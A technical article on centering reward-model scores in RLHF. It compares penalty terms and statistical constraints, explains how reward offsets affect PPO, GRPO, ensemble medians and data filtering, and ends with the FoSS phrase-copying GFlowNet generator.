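$$\epsilon\,(1 - \sigma(d))\,\|h_w - h_l\|^2$$

so, with equal prediction errors, a pair whose hidden states lie twice as far apart gains margin four times as fast from its own updates. A human reference that differs from the policy sample in layout, register and length can build up a large lead this way. The size of a margin then partly measures how different the two texts look to the network, and someone who later uses the score as a reward will read it as a measure of how much better one text is.

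Xie and colleagues' remedy of weighting each pair by the inverse of its distance changes how quickly each pair's margin grows. It leaves the offset undetermined because the loss still depends only on $d$. Separable pairs still have no finite best margin because every pair's loss keeps falling as its margin grows.

Label smoothing does create one. It treats each label as wrong with a small probability $\alpha$, so the loss becomes

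$$-(1 - \alpha)\log \sigma(d) - \alpha \log \sigma(-d)$$

With label smoothing, the gradient of the loss is zero at a margin of $d = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, which is 2.20 for the common choice $\alpha = 0.1$, and training reduces any larger margin. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, smoothing lowered the average score on RewardBench from 72.3 to 70.0 for the Gemma model and from 75.2 to 74.4 for the Llama model. They suggest that smoothing further weakens the already weak updates on pairs with similar hidden states. The smoothed loss also leaves the offset free because, like the original pairwise loss, it depends only on the margin.

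### Two penalties with one name

Score centering adds a term to the loss that depends on the scores themselves and not just on their difference. Researchers use the name for two different terms. Both are easiest to understand in terms of the sum and the difference of the scores in a pair:

$$s = r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l), \qquad d = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

Together $s$ and $d$ contain the same information as the two scores. Adding a constant offset $C$ to both scores changes $s$ by $2C$ but leaves the margin $d$ unchanged.

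Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, proposed the squared-sum penalty. They wanted to combine several reward models by taking, say, the median of their scores, which means little if each model has its own offset. With coefficient $\eta$, the loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma(d) + \eta\, s^2$$

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and the centering penalty depends only on their sum, so the two terms don't compete for a single pair. The penalty is zero whenever the scores are equal and opposite, whatever the margin between them. For a single pair, the size of $\eta$ therefore affects only how quickly the sum reaches zero, not where the scores end up.

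The equation in Eisenstein and colleagues' paper has the wrong sign. It adds $\eta s^2$ to the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood, which training should maximise, so one could improve the objective without limit by adding an ever larger constant to every score. They clearly mean a penalty, since their text describes regularising the sum of the scores towards zero. Di and colleagues give the formula with the correct sign, as does Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a list of papers whose methods TRL supports.

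Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, used the sum-of-squares penalty. They cut mathematical web pages into openings and continuations, treated the true continuation of each opening as preferred, and treated the continuations of other openings in the same batch as dispreferred. They credit their penalty to Eisenstein and colleagues, but it squares each score before adding. For one pair, with coefficient $c$, the loss is

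$$L = -\log \sigma(d) + c\,\big( r(x, y_w)^2 + r(x, y_l)^2 \big) = -\log \sigma(d) + \frac{c}{2}\big( s^2 + d^2 \big)$$

The second form follows from substituting $(s + d)/2$ and $(s - d)/2$ for the two scores. The cross terms cancel but a $d^2$ term remains, so the penalty limits both the offset and the margin. Fan and colleagues wanted both effects because they worried that the offset would drift and that training on weak labels would inflate the margins, amplify accidental correlations and produce a few extremely high scores.

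The opening example shows the difference. Both penalties have a coefficient of 0.01 here.

| | Scores 7 and 5 | Scores 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum $s$ | 12 | 0 |
| Margin $d$ | 2 | 2 |
| Bradley–Terry loss | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Squared-sum penalty | 1.44 | 0 |
| Sum-of-squares penalty | 0.74 | 0.02 |

Subtracting 6 from both scores reduces the squared-sum penalty to zero and the sum-of-squares penalty to 0.02, which remains because of the margin of 2. The table shows that this shift lowers the squared-sum penalty by 1.44 and the sum-of-squares penalty by 0.72, so with equal coefficients, the squared-sum penalty acts on the offset twice as strongly.

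The squared-sum penalty can lower the score of the preferred text. When the human reference scores 7 and the policy sample scores 5, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the reference up and the sample down, each with a force of 0.119. The penalty pushes both down with a force of 0.24, leaving a net downward force of 0.121 on the reference and 0.359 on the sample. The gap still widens as fast as it would without the penalty. The sum-of-squares penalty pushes the reference down with a force of 0.14 and the sample with 0.10, so the gap widens about 17% more slowly.

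### How far the sum-of-squares penalty holds margins back

For a pair that the human reference always wins, the squared-sum penalty leaves the margin growing forever. The sum-of-squares penalty stops it where the two forces on the margin balance:

$$c\,d = 1 - \sigma(d)$$

| Coefficient $c$ | Final margin | Predicted probability that the reference wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.966 |
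| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.836 |

These values assume that scores can move independently. A network's scores cannot, so the values give only a rough sense of scale. Unlike $\eta$ for an isolated pair, the coefficient sets the spread of the scores, so tuning it also changes how strongly the reward will later act against the KL penalty.

The penalty shrinks correct margins as well as inflated ones. If readers prefer one text to another 80% of the time, the correct margin is 1.39, and the penalty reduces it to 1.31 at $c = 0.01$ and to 0.90 at $c = 0.1$. The reduction at $c = 0.01$ seems acceptable, given that the same penalty brings an infinite margin down to 3.36. At $c = 0.1$, however, the model predicts that readers will prefer the better-liked text only 71% of the time, which is a serious error.

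### Several texts for one prompt

The squared-sum penalty does not affect the margin of a single isolated pair, but it can affect margins when texts appear in more than one pair. Suppose annotators compare three texts in all three possible pairs. If the scores in every pair sum to zero, then $r_1 = -r_2$, $r_1 = -r_3$ and $r_2 = -r_3$, which is possible only if all three scores are zero. Any scores that rank the three texts therefore incur a penalty. For example, scores of 2, 0 and −2 are centred as a group, but their pair sums are 2, 0 and −2, and the squares of these add up to 8. This total can be reduced only by drawing the scores closer together.

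One human reference set against several policy samples is a less restrictive case. The pair sums can all be zero if the reference scores 2 and every sample scores −2. But then all the samples have the same score. Write $H$ for the reference's score, and $\bar r$ and $\text{Var}(r)$ for the mean and variance of the samples' scores. The average squared sum is

$$(H + \bar r)^2 + \text{Var}(r)$$

The first term fixes the offset without affecting the gap between the reference and the average sample. The second penalises differences among the samples. If the reference scores 3 and three samples score 1, −1 and −3, the average penalty is 6.67, of which 4 comes from the offset and 2.67 from the variance. Subtracting 1 from every score removes the 4. At a coefficient of 0.01, the remaining 2.67 adds 0.027 to the loss, which is more than half the average Bradley–Terry loss of 0.049 on those three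 pairs.

The sum-of-squares penalty contains the same variance term, so both penalties shrink differences among samples in the same way. They differ only in how they treat the gap between samples and references. Best-of-$n$ and group-relative training compare policy samples with one another, so they depend on the differences that both penalties shrink and never use the gap to references directly.

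Something similar happens even when each prompt has only one pair, unless the network memorises the pairs. On a new prompt, it scores each text without access to the other, so it can't make the two scores cancel exactly. The centering penalty then favours less extreme scores, both high and low.

### Where the new zero lies

Centering puts zero halfway between the average human reference and the average policy sample for a prompt. That is a convention, and it differs from the zero that a cross-entropy discriminator would learn, where a text scores zero if people and the policy are equally likely to write it. With a small coefficient and the ideal authorship score, such a text gets a centred score of

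$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big( D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) - D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \big)$$

The two divergences are often close, so the two zeros nearly coincide. They differ more when the policy is much less varied than people are. If people choose evenly between two continuations and the policy generates one of them 99% of the time, the divergences are 0.64 and 1.61. A text equally likely under both would then score −0.49, so a positive centred score doesn't mean "more likely human than not".

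Centering also changes how scores look when pooled across prompts. Di and colleagues, who used the squared-sum penalty, credit it with making good and bad answers easier to separate, and point to a plot in which the two groups of scores barely overlap. The penalty doesn't have this effect within a pair, but it can across prompts. If one prompt's answers score 7 and 5 and another's score −2 and −4, the bad answer to the first prompt outscores the good answer to the second, and the two groups overlap in a pooled plot. Centering changes both pairs of scores to 1 and −1, which separates the groups completely without changing either margin. A plot of one trained model's scores can't show how much of the separation comes from centering.

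### Subtracting a mean afterwards

A developer can also leave the loss unchanged and shift the scores after training. An older edition of Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* page describes subtracting the model's average score as the common practice. Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. also normalised their finished reward models in the early work described above. Shifting the scores requires no coefficient to tune and preserves every margin exactly.

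Subtracting one mean from all scores, however, does not remove the differences between prompts. In the example with two prompts, the four scores 7, 5, −2 and −4 have a mean of 1.5. Subtracting it gives 5.5, 3.5, −3.5 and −5.5, so the offsets of the two prompts are still 9 apart. Removing $C(x)$ requires subtracting a separate mean for each prompt. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses such a constant to give the reward a mean of roughly zero for every prompt, and cites more stable training across prompts as the benefit. Estimating the constant requires several scored texts per prompt, which group-relative training already has. For a system that scores one text at a time, a penalty during training is more convenient, because the network learns to predict the offset of a new prompt from the prompt and the text alone.

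The mean also depends on which texts are used to compute it. Averaging over policy samples sets zero at the policy's typical quality, while averaging over human references sets it at the typical quality of those references. If the policy improves, the zero computed from its earlier samples will no longer match its typical quality.

### What statisticians do

Statisticians faced this ambiguity long before anyone used neural networks to score text, and they usually settle it with a constraint. Wu and colleagues compare the two most common ones. The reference constraint sets one competitor's score to zero, and the sum constraint makes all the scores add up to zero. Both work, as does setting any weighted sum of the scores to zero, provided the weights don't add up to zero. For a pair of texts, a condition on $s$ can therefore fix the offset, but a condition on $d$ cannot, because its weights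 add up to zero.

The choice of constraint changes the uncertainty of each score but not the differences between scores. Suppose the estimated margin $d$ between two competitors has variance $V$. Under the reference constraint, the scores are 0 and $d$, with a total variance of $V$. Under the sum constraint, they are $d/2$ and $-d/2$, each with variance $V/4$, for a total of $V/2$. Wu and colleagues prove that the sum constraint always gives the smallest total variance. They also show that a badly chosen reference, such as a competitor with few matches, makes every other score more uncertain. The squared-sum penalty is a soft version of the sum constraint, applied one pair at a time because nobody can list every possible response to a prompt. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, apply the same idea to the sum of scores over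 a whole batch.

A constraint fixes the offset but does not prevent infinite margins. To prevent them, statisticians add a ridge penalty, which is a coefficient times the sum of all squared scores. "Ridge penalty" is an older name for the sum-of-squares penalty. Glickman describes two alternatives that add imaginary results to the data.

Pseudo-games give every pair of competitors a small number $\delta$ of extra wins in each direction. The analyst can choose $\delta$ by deciding how much a single victory should count. If one win and no losses should imply a 99% chance of winning again, then $\delta = 1/98$, and the margin is 4.60 instead of infinity. For a preference model, this is the same as label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.01$, up to a rescaling of the loss. Pseudo-games affect only score differences, so the offset still needs a constraint.

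The other method introduces a phantom player whose strength is zero by definition. Every real competitor gets one win and one loss against the phantom, each with a small weight $\rho$. The phantom anchors the scale, so this method fixes the offset and limits the margins at once. Its penalty on a score $r$ is

$$-\rho\,\big( \log \sigma(r) + \log \sigma(-r) \big) \approx \rho\left( 2\log 2 + \frac{r^2}{4} \right) \quad \text{for small } r$$

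so near zero it behaves like a ridge penalty with coefficient $\rho/4$. This gives the sum-of-squares penalty a concrete interpretation. A coefficient of 0.01 corresponds to $\rho = 0.04$, as if each text had won and lost one twenty-fifth of a match against an opponent of strength zero. That is very little evidence, and it is easy to see why real comparisons would outweigh it when they disagree with one another, and why it still prevents infinite scores when they don't.

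Far from zero, the phantom player's penalty grows linearly, while the ridge penalty grows quadratically. Moving a score from 0 to 7 adds 0.49 to a ridge penalty with coefficient 0.01, but only 0.22 to the matching phantom player's penalty. A preference model trained with a phantom player would therefore tolerate outlying scores more readily. When Glickman applied the methods to the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season, tuned versions of both came close to the ridge estimates. But baseball teams regularly beat each other, so their scores stay near zero, where the penalties agree. Pairs of human and generated text would be a much harder test.

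| Method | Offset | Margin when one side always wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss alone | free | grows without limit |
| Label smoothing, pseudo-games | free | finite |
| Subtracting one overall mean | still differs between prompts | grows without limit |
| Sum constraint | fixed | grows without limit |
| Squared-sum penalty | pulled to zero | grows without limit for a single pair |
| Sum-of-squares (ridge) penalty, phantom player | pulled to zero | finite |

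### The setting in TRL

Most developers who use score centering will encounter it as the `center_rewards_coefficient` option in TRL's reward-model trainer. Setting this option turns on the squared-sum penalty, with the option's value as $\eta$. Hugging Face leaves it off by default and recommends a value of 0.01. The example in the Hugging Face paper list also uses 0.01, in documentation that names version 1.10.0 as the latest stable release. Eisenstein and colleagues introduce $\eta$ only as "a small positive value".

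EasyDeL, another training library, has an option with the same name. Its *reward config* page lists a default of 0.1, although the example there uses 0.01. A developer who moves a training script from TRL to EasyDeL without setting the coefficient will therefore go from no centering to ten times the strength that Hugging Face recommends. Neither default includes the sum-of-squares penalty of Fan and colleagues. To limit the margins as well as the offset in TRL, a developer has to add that penalty to the loss or turn on weight decay, which limits the scores only indirectly, through the weights.

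## Which uses of the reward depend on where its zero lies?

Whether score centering is worthwhile depends on how a developer uses the scores. A use depends on where the zero lies if replacing $r(x, y)$ with $r(x, y) + C(x)$ changes the outcome.

### Where the offset cancels

Adding an offset $C(x)$ to every score for a prompt preserves their order, so best-of-$n$ selects the same text. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, add that the offset cancels when a developer compares two policies by their average scores on the same prompts. It does not cancel if the policies answer different prompts.

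Normalisation removes the offset from the KL-penalised optimum too, as shown earlier. More generally, the offset raises every policy's average score on a prompt by $C(x)$, so the ranking of policies stays the same even if none of them can reach the optimum.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive how much average reward the optimal policy gains over the starting one:

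$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big( D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*) \big)$$

An offset cancels on the left side of the equation and doesn't appear on the right. For the ideal authorship score at $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy is $p$, and the gain equals the average margin between human references and policy samples. In experiments on safety and summarisation, best-of-$n$ came close to the theoretical limit on reward for a given KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. We therefore can't infer from the optimum alone how an offset affects a real training run.

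GRPO training does not depend on where the reward's zero lies. Adding $C(x)$ to every score in a group raises the group mean by $C(x)$ and does not change the standard deviation, so scores of 102, 101, 101 and 100 give the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0. The offset also cancels in REINFORCE Leave One Out, a related algorithm described by Lambert, which subtracts from each score the average score of the other texts in the group. Fan and colleagues used their centred preference model as a reward for GRPO, so any benefit of centering in that run must have come from changes to the relative scores, which their sum-of-squares penalty also affects.

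### PPO

In PPO the offset cancels only on average. The ideal policy gradient for a prompt is the average of $r(x, y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the policy's texts, and the offset contributes

$$C(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = C(x)\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = C(x)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

A training step estimates this average from a few samples. Suppose the policy writes each of two texts half the time, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the first. Then $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0.5 for the first text and −0.5 for the second. If the scores are 1 and −1, either sample gives a gradient estimate of 0.5, which equals the true gradient. If the scores are 7 and 5, the first text gives 3.5 and the second gives −2.5. The average is still 0.5, but half of the samples move the policy toward the lower-scoring text.

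PPO's value network is meant to remove this noise. It predicts the expected score, here 6, and subtracting 6 brings both estimates back to 0.5. But the network has to learn the offset first. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that two rewards differing only by an offset can produce different PPO updates if the value network starts from the same weights. In the simplest case, a one-token text, the advantage is $r - V$, where $V$ is the predicted value. Adding $C(x)$ to the reward leaves the advantage unchanged only if $V$ also rises by $C(x)$, which it hasn't done at the start of training.

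Their alternative samples two texts per prompt and needs no value network, because the gradient depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[ \big( r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) \big)\, \nabla \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} \right]$$

On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred this method's answers to PPO's 57% of the time. But the method also drops PPO's token-by-token estimates, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of the offset alone.

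The value network's initial error depends on its initial weights. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes the usual choice, copying the reward model. The copy includes the constant $b$ from the reward model's final layer, so an offset that comes from $b$ is present from the first step. An offset that varies by prompt is less certain to carry over, because the reward model learned to produce a score only at the last token, while the value network has to make a prediction at every token. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) recommends pre-training the copied network before PPO begins, which gives it time to learn the remaining offset. Subtracting a mean from the rewards but not from the copied value network's predictions introduces a mismatch equal to that mean.

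Standardising the scores doesn't solve the problem either. Most open-source PPO implementations standardise rewards before using them, according to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025). In the earlier example, where the answers to one prompt score 7 and 5 and the answers to the other score −2 and −4, standardising all four together gives 1.19, 0.76, −0.76 and −1.19. Until the value network learns the two offsets, PPO will encourage the worse answer to the first prompt and discourage the better answer to the second. *Secrets of RLHF* also clips the scores. Clipping at one standard deviation from the mean would cut both margins from 2 to 1.11, although none of the answers is unusual for its prompt.

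The effect of replacing a learned score with a fixed penalty also depends on the offset. *Tulu 3* (2024) gives a penalty of −10 to texts that don't finish within the length limit. Its rewards came from automatic checks, whose scale the developers knew. With a learned score, if finished texts for a prompt score about 7, an unfinished one ends up 17 points below them, but if they score about −12, it ends up 2 points above them. GRPO has the same problem. Adding −10 to the score instead of replacing it avoids the problem.

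The most direct evidence on whether the location of zero matters comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They trained a policy with PPO to give helpful answers, and found that subtracting a reference value for each prompt from the scores made no difference to performance. The runs lasted 20,000 steps and converged, so the value network had plenty of time to adapt. The experiment covered only one task and a small policy, but the result fits the theory, in which an offset makes early training noisier without changing the goal.

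### The median of several models

Offsets cause real problems when a developer combines several preference models by taking the median or minimum of their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues introduced the squared-sum penalty for this reason. Suppose three models score texts A and B for the same prompt. Models 1 and 3 prefer A by 2 points, and model 2 prefers B by 2 points.

| | A, centred | B, centred | Offset | A, with offset | B, with offset |
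|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | −1 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Model 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 1 | −1 | −10 | −9 | −11 |
| Median | 1 | −1 | | −1 | 1 |

With centred scores, the median is higher for A, as are the scores from two of the three models. With the offsets, model 2 always has the middle score, so the median is higher for B, even though no model's preference has changed. The minimum similarly becomes model 3's score, so the developer runs three models but uses the score of only one.

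The mean of the models' scores is safe to use, because the offsets add the same amount to both texts. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement between models. This is not safe, because the variance of the shifted scores includes twice the covariance between scores and offsets. A text therefore loses points if the models that score it highly happen to have high offsets.

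Centering makes the models' zeros comparable but doesn't change the spread of their scores. A model whose margins are five times as wide as the others' will still give the minimum score for most of the texts it rates poorly. Models trained on labels for single texts, such as whether a summary is factual, don't need centering because their labels already fix the zero.

### Selection across prompts

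Rules such as "keep every text that scores above 0" and "keep the top 30% of a large pool" compare scores across prompts, so offsets affect which texts pass. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that developers should not remove the offsets before filtering.

Their main pool had 378 prompts with four responses each, all rated by people for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each of six reward models, the 30% of responses with the highest raw scores were selected. These had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the model's average score for twelve other responses to the same prompt. This did not change the order within each prompt, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

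The reason is that some prompts had better answers than others, and the raw scores partly reflected this. Across prompts, the average score correlated with the average rating at 0.40 to 0.58. After the subtraction, each selection of 454 responses contained 29 to 102 fewer from the one-third of prompts with the best answers.

This is surprising, since the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't train a model to recognize which prompts have better answers. Three of the six models were trained on pairwise preferences, and two of those three lost the most from the subtraction. The most likely explanation is that the network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a feature that marks a good answer to one prompt also raises the scores of good answers to others. The offset therefore contains some information, even though the loss doesn't constrain it. A centering penalty would probably remove some of this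 information too, because it pulls the scores for every prompt towards the same mean, but *Poolwise* tested only subtraction after training.

Raw scores are still a poor basis for a fixed threshold. Thresholds that kept 30% of responses in one half of the pool kept 26–35% in the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46–60% of a related dataset. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on ratings instead of pairs selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than those its Bradley–Terry counterpart selected. It is unclear how much this matters for the trained policy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference between policies trained on data filtered with raw scores and with centred scores.

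### The log-sigmoid of a single score

The Bradley–Terry loss applies the log-sigmoid to the difference between two scores, so any offset they share cancels. If the log-sigmoid is applied to a single score instead, the result depends on the offset. The table shows two texts whose scores differ by one point, under three offsets.

| Offset | Scores | Difference in $\log \sigma(r)$ | Relative boost to the better text at $\beta = 1$ |
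|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −4 and −5 | 0.989 | 2.69 |
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 0.186 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 8 and 7 | 0.0006 | 1.0006 |

The last column gives the factor by which the KL-penalised optimum raises the better text's probability relative to the other's. With the raw score it would be 2.72 in every row. The slope of $\log \sigma(r)$ is $1 - \sigma(r)$, which is close to 1 for very negative scores and close to 0 for high ones, so the offset determines whether the reward distinguishes between the texts or saturates. Best-of-$n$ is unaffected because the log-sigmoid preserves order. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can scale the tiny differences back up to ordinary size, but this also amplifies any noise in them.

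Wang and colleagues chose this shape deliberately. Their aim was a policy that writes what the starting policy would write given that the text is good. By Bayes' rule, such a policy has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$. The KL-penalised optimum at $\beta = 1$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x, y)}$ for a reward $u$, so the two match if $u$ is the log-probability that the text is good. They call a text good if it would beat a reference text for the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula then gives

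$$u(x, y) = \log \sigma\big( r(x, y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x) \big)$$

Here $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference text's score. Any offset appears in both scores, so it cancels before the log-sigmoid is applied. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, the reference score was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt.

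The transformation reduces the reward gained by improving an already good text. Suppose one text would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. At $\beta = 1$, the raw score favours the second by a factor of 10, and the transformed score by a factor of 1.01. The smaller factor seems more sensible, because the preference model probably can't tell two such texts apart reliably.

In their experiments, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every distance from the starting policy. Of the transformation's two steps, centering alone made no difference, as described above, and the log-sigmoid without centering did worse than the raw score. This is what we would expect from the table, since an uncentered score may lie on either the steep or the flat part of the curve.

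*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the sigmoid itself, $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, averaged over several reference texts from the starting policy. The centred versions of the functions it tested had consistently higher win rates than the uncentred ones. The sigmoid is flat at both ends, so it depends even more on a good zero. A two-point difference in score changes the reward by 0.46 between −1 and 1, but by only 0.006 between 5 and 7. After one epoch of PPO with a 2-billion-parameter model, the sigmoid version had a length-controlled win rate of 71% against the starting policy, compared with 48% for Wang and colleagues' transformation and 0.1% for the raw score. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to steadier training of the value network, and they found a smaller effect with GRPO, which has no value network.

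Their zero lies at the starting policy's own level, whereas a centering penalty puts it halfway between human references and policy samples. This difference matters with a sigmoid. If references score about 3 and samples about −3, the policy starts where the sigmoid's slope is only 0.045, so early improvements barely raise the reward. The log-sigmoid's slope at the same point is 0.95, so it would be the better choice for a centered authorship score, at least while the policy's text is still easy to tell from human writing.

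*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) replaces the single-text score with the probability that the policy's answer beats a known good answer to the same prompt, so there is no offset to account for. This creates a dilemma in designing the value network. If the network takes the good answer as input, it uses information that the policy lacks. If it doesn't, it has to predict the outcome of a comparison from only one of the two answers.

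### Adding transformed rewards

Developers often want text that is good in more than one way, such as helpful and harmless, and add up the scores of separate models. Offsets cancel when the raw sums of two texts are compared, but a high score on one property can make up for a low score on the other. In Wang and colleagues' example, a text that beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties has the same raw sum as one that beats it 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second.

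Adding the transformed scores, by contrast, multiplies the probabilities. If the judgements on the two properties are independent, the sum is the log of the probability that the text is good in both respects. That probability is 0.81 for the balanced text and 0.45 for the other, a ratio of 1.8 in favour of the balanced text.

The result now depends on both models' zeros. Suppose the second model's scores for this prompt are 5 points too low. Its probabilities fall from 0.90 to 0.06 for the balanced text and from 0.99 to 0.40 for the lopsided text. The products become 0.05 and 0.18, so the lopsided text now scores 3.5 times as high as the balanced one. The offset reverses the choice here, though it did not affect the choice based on the raw sum.

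### Is the sigmoid of a centred score a probability?

With authorship labels, it is tempting to read $\sigma(r)$ as the probability that a person wrote the text. If half of the texts for a prompt are human, Bayes' rule gives that probability as

$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x) + q(y \mid x)} = \sigma\!\left( \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} \right)$$

So the reading is correct only if the score equals the log-ratio with no offset, and centering generally leaves an offset. The two true log-ratios in a pair sum on average to $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) - D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$. Centering pulls this sum to zero, which shifts every score for the prompt by half this difference.

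In the earlier example, people choose evenly between two continuations and the policy writes one of them 99% of the time. The true probability that a person wrote the continuation the policy usually writes is 34%, but the centred score gives 24%. For the other continuation, the true probability is 98% and the centred score gives 97%. Over equal numbers of human and policy texts, the centred probabilities average 42% instead of 50%.

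The error can be much larger for long texts, because the divergences add up over tokens. If they differ by 0.02 per token, the average pair sum after 200 tokens is 4. A text that people and the policy are equally likely to write then gets a centred score of −2, which the sigmoid converts to a 12% chance of human authorship. A single correction for all prompts can't fix this, because the error varies between prompts.

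The spread of the rewards causes a separate error. Margins that keep growing during training move $\sigma(r)$ towards 0 or 1, even if the zero is in the right place.

$\sigma(r)$ is the model's probability that the text would beat another text with a score of zero. For a centred authorship score, that other text is a hypothetical one whose score is halfway between the average for human references and the average for policy samples. A developer who wants the probability of human authorship would do better with the cross-entropy loss described earlier.

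## How did one text generator use such a reward?

Xue and colleagues presented *Flow of Spans* at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their generator, FoSS, continues Wikipedia passages from an opening of about 32 tokens. Part of its reward is the log-sigmoid of a centred authorship score. FoSS is tiny by current standards because most of its parts start from GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

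### Building a text from phrases

An ordinary language model adds one token at a time, but FoSS can also add a phrase of two to eight tokens copied from a retrieved document. A search system first finds 1,024 documents on topics similar to the opening, and every phrase of that length in them becomes a candidate. One network turns the text so far into a vector, and another does the same for each candidate. The better the two vectors match, the more likely the policy is to append that phrase. A stop action ends the text.

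The policy can therefore produce the same sentence in several ways. It can write "the old town hall" as "the old" plus "town hall", as "the" plus "old town hall", or word by word. Xue and colleagues argue that earlier phrase-copying generators ignored this and learned whichever division their training data contained. Xue and colleagues instead train the policy on several random divisions of each passage into phrases.

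### Sampling in proportion to reward

Xue and colleagues trained the policy as a generative flow network (GFlowNet). In a tutorial, Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) define this as a policy that builds objects step by step and produces each one with probability proportional to its reward. If three texts have rewards of 5, 4 and 1, a fully trained GFlowNet generates them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, whereas a policy that maximises reward always generates the first.

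Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts, so training compares texts that lie on the same path. Suppose the policy has written a complete sentence $y$. It can stop there, or it can write another sentence to get the longer text $y'$ and stop then. Both endings require reaching $y$ first, so that probability cancels from their ratio, and proportional sampling means

$$\frac{P(\text{stop} \mid y)}{P(y \to y')\,P(\text{stop} \mid y')} = \frac{R(y)}{R(y')}$$

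where $R$ is the reward. The training loss is the square of the log of the mismatch between the two sides. Say the rewards are 0.4 and 0.2, so the policy should stop at $y$ twice as often as it goes on to $y'$ and stops. If it currently stops with probability 0.5 and takes the longer option with probability 0.05, the ratio is 10 instead of 2, and the loss is $(\log 5)^2 = 2.59$.

With phrases, the same text can be generated by more than one route. If a text had three routes, each with a probability proportional to the full reward, it would appear three times as often as it should. The full loss therefore divides each text's reward among its routes.

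Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, were the first to fine-tune language models with GFlowNet training. In their simplest experiment, they asked a 6-billion-parameter model for a random integer between 0 and 100, and it heavily favoured some numbers. PPO taught it to produce valid numbers but left the skew, because every valid number earned the same reward and evening out the distribution would not have increased it. GFlowNet training cut the KL divergence from the uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

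The contrast with reinforcement learning is smaller when a KL penalty is included, because a GFlowNet and a KL-penalised policy can then be trained towards the same distribution by different methods. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to sample in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x, y)}$. This is the KL-penalised optimum derived earlier, apart from the convention for $\beta$, which multiplies the reward here. The paper also shows that a closely related GFlowNet loss has the same expected gradient as the KL divergence between the policy and its target.

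*Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (Wang, Lu and Wang, 2026) reports that language models tuned as GFlowNets still tend to collapse onto a few openings and favour certain lengths. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies GFlowNet training to large reasoning models.

### The preference model and the reward

The preference model in FoSS is a GPT-2 network with all its weights fine-tuned. In each training pair, $y^+$ is a human continuation from the training set and $y^-$ is one that the initial policy wrote. With $f$ for the score, the loss averaged over pairs is

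$$L = -\log \sigma\big( f(y^+) - f(y^-) - m \big) + \lambda\,\big( f(y^+) + f(y^-) \big)^2$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with an optional margin $m$, plus the squared-sum penalty with weight $\lambda$. The penalty matters because the reward uses the sigmoid of a single score.

The reward for a finished text combines this score with the probability $p_{\text{LM}}$ that a second GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same corpus, gives to the continuation:

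$$R(y) = \exp\big( \alpha \log p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \alpha) \log \sigma(f(y)) \big) = p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\; \sigma(f(y))^{1 - \alpha}$$

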